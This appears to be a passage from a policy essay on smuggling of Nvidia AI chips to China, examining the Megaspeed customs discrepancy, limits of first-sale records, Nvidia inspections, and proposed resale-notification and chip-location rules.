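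Epoch AI argues that gray-market sellers are partly observable because they need customers. Reporters can visit a stall in Huaqiangbei or search Xiaohongshu, while a company that smuggles chips for its own use has no reason to tell anyone. On this view, resale inside China is one of the easier stages to see.

Nobody could estimate the number of vendors without seeing their offers, so Epoch AI is right about the market as a whole. But an advertisement rarely shows where the chips came from, and even the seller may not know.

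An analyst can use sale offers to estimate the size of the trade, even if some are fake or duplicated, but a prosecutor has to connect particular chips with a particular export. The prosecutor may find it easier to trace an unadvertised server with a known first buyer than one that three shops are openly offering.

Lawful sellers of used chips also advertise, but when a listing disappears, as Core 4's did, no public record shows whether the chips have a new owner.

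### Megaspeed and the limits of first-sale records

If a first owner can hide tens of thousands of chips, records from the first sale are less useful than assumed in the argument. The main test of this is the Megaspeed case, which involves new chips rather than used ones. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips.

Megaspeed imported about 136,000 GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. Nvidia counted about 86,000 during visits to 12 data centers in three countries. The difference of about 50,000 is 37% of the imports.

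Timing could explain part of the gap. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nvidia said in mid-November that everything was where it should be. If the 136,000 total includes those processors and Nvidia made its visits before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the gap.

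In December 2025 Nvidia gave Bloomberg a different explanation, saying it had checked more Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it declined to say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data center operators on Nvidia's list told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that, so it's unclear whether its list or the operators' answers were wrong.

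Nvidia's own restrictions are also hard to interpret. The company put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that The New York Times found a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. The chips may have come from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments.

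Even basic facts about Megaspeed are in dispute. Bloomberg reports that the executive who called herself its chief executive never formally held that position, while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes her as the chief executive at the time. Megaspeed said Singapore's investigation had ended without action against it, but the ministry said on 12 November 2026 that the investigation was continuing.

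On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send them any item subject to US export rules. BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

Megaspeed is good evidence that a first owner can be opaque, but Bloomberg could still calculate a gap from customs and Nvidia figures. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials also noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Nobody could make either comparison for a dealer who had bought used H100s from thirty owners within the United States, because customs data don't cover those purchases, Nvidia has no reason to visit the dealer, and a dealer doesn't need a data center.

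Investigators also have to obtain the records. The US began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that BIS staff later had to send requests to Nvidia through a senior official or get his approval. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". If the sources are right, even a well-documented first sale can be difficult to investigate.

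### When Nvidia inspects a buyer

Nvidia sometimes has contact with buyers further down the chain. In one brokered deal, it inspected the end customer, a Chinese electrical appliance company that had ordered $120 million of H100 servers.

The visit probably has little relevance to used chips, because it was prompted by the size of the order, and a company that buys three hundred old servers from a dealer doesn't order anything from Nvidia.

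The inspection doesn't seem to have prevented the diversion, since Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled. In other cases, according to Tom's Hardware, companies removed the GPUs from servers after an inspection, so a visit is at best evidence of what was in the building that day.

### The hardest stage to see may carry few chips

Poor visibility doesn't imply a large flow. The Supermicro case alone accounts for about 80,000 new GPUs in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. A smuggler who bought used servers in lots of forty, with eight GPUs each, would need 250 such purchases to match it:

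80,000 / (40 × 8) = 250

Each purchase gives a suspicious seller or a tipster another chance to expose the scheme. An agency with few inspectors may therefore do better to examine the largest first buyers, even though their sales are already the best documented.

Epoch AI's table contains only smuggling cases that someone discovered, and officials are least likely to discover those involving used chips resold within the United States. The table therefore can't show that few of these chips are smuggled.

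### Resale notification and location checks

Resale notification would create the missing record between one owner and the next, while location checks could show that a chip had reached China or had stopped responding. Notification is still only a proposal. Grunewald and Fist's version covers large transfers with a foreign element, so BIS would not hear about the sale from Arizona to Ohio, and a smuggler could choose not to report. Location checks are closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate's version of the annual defense bill includes it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering it on 3 December.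 The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of detecting diversion in chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose periodic audits over electronic checks, and the rule would again not cover domestic resales. Both measures would miss many chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) explains that verifying locations means first finding each chip and then keeping it under observation. Nobody knows where all the resold chips are today. Nvidia could perhaps update H100s whose owners cooperate, but no location check seems to exist for the A100, so an A100 that has been in Shenzhen since 2021 would probably never appear in either system.
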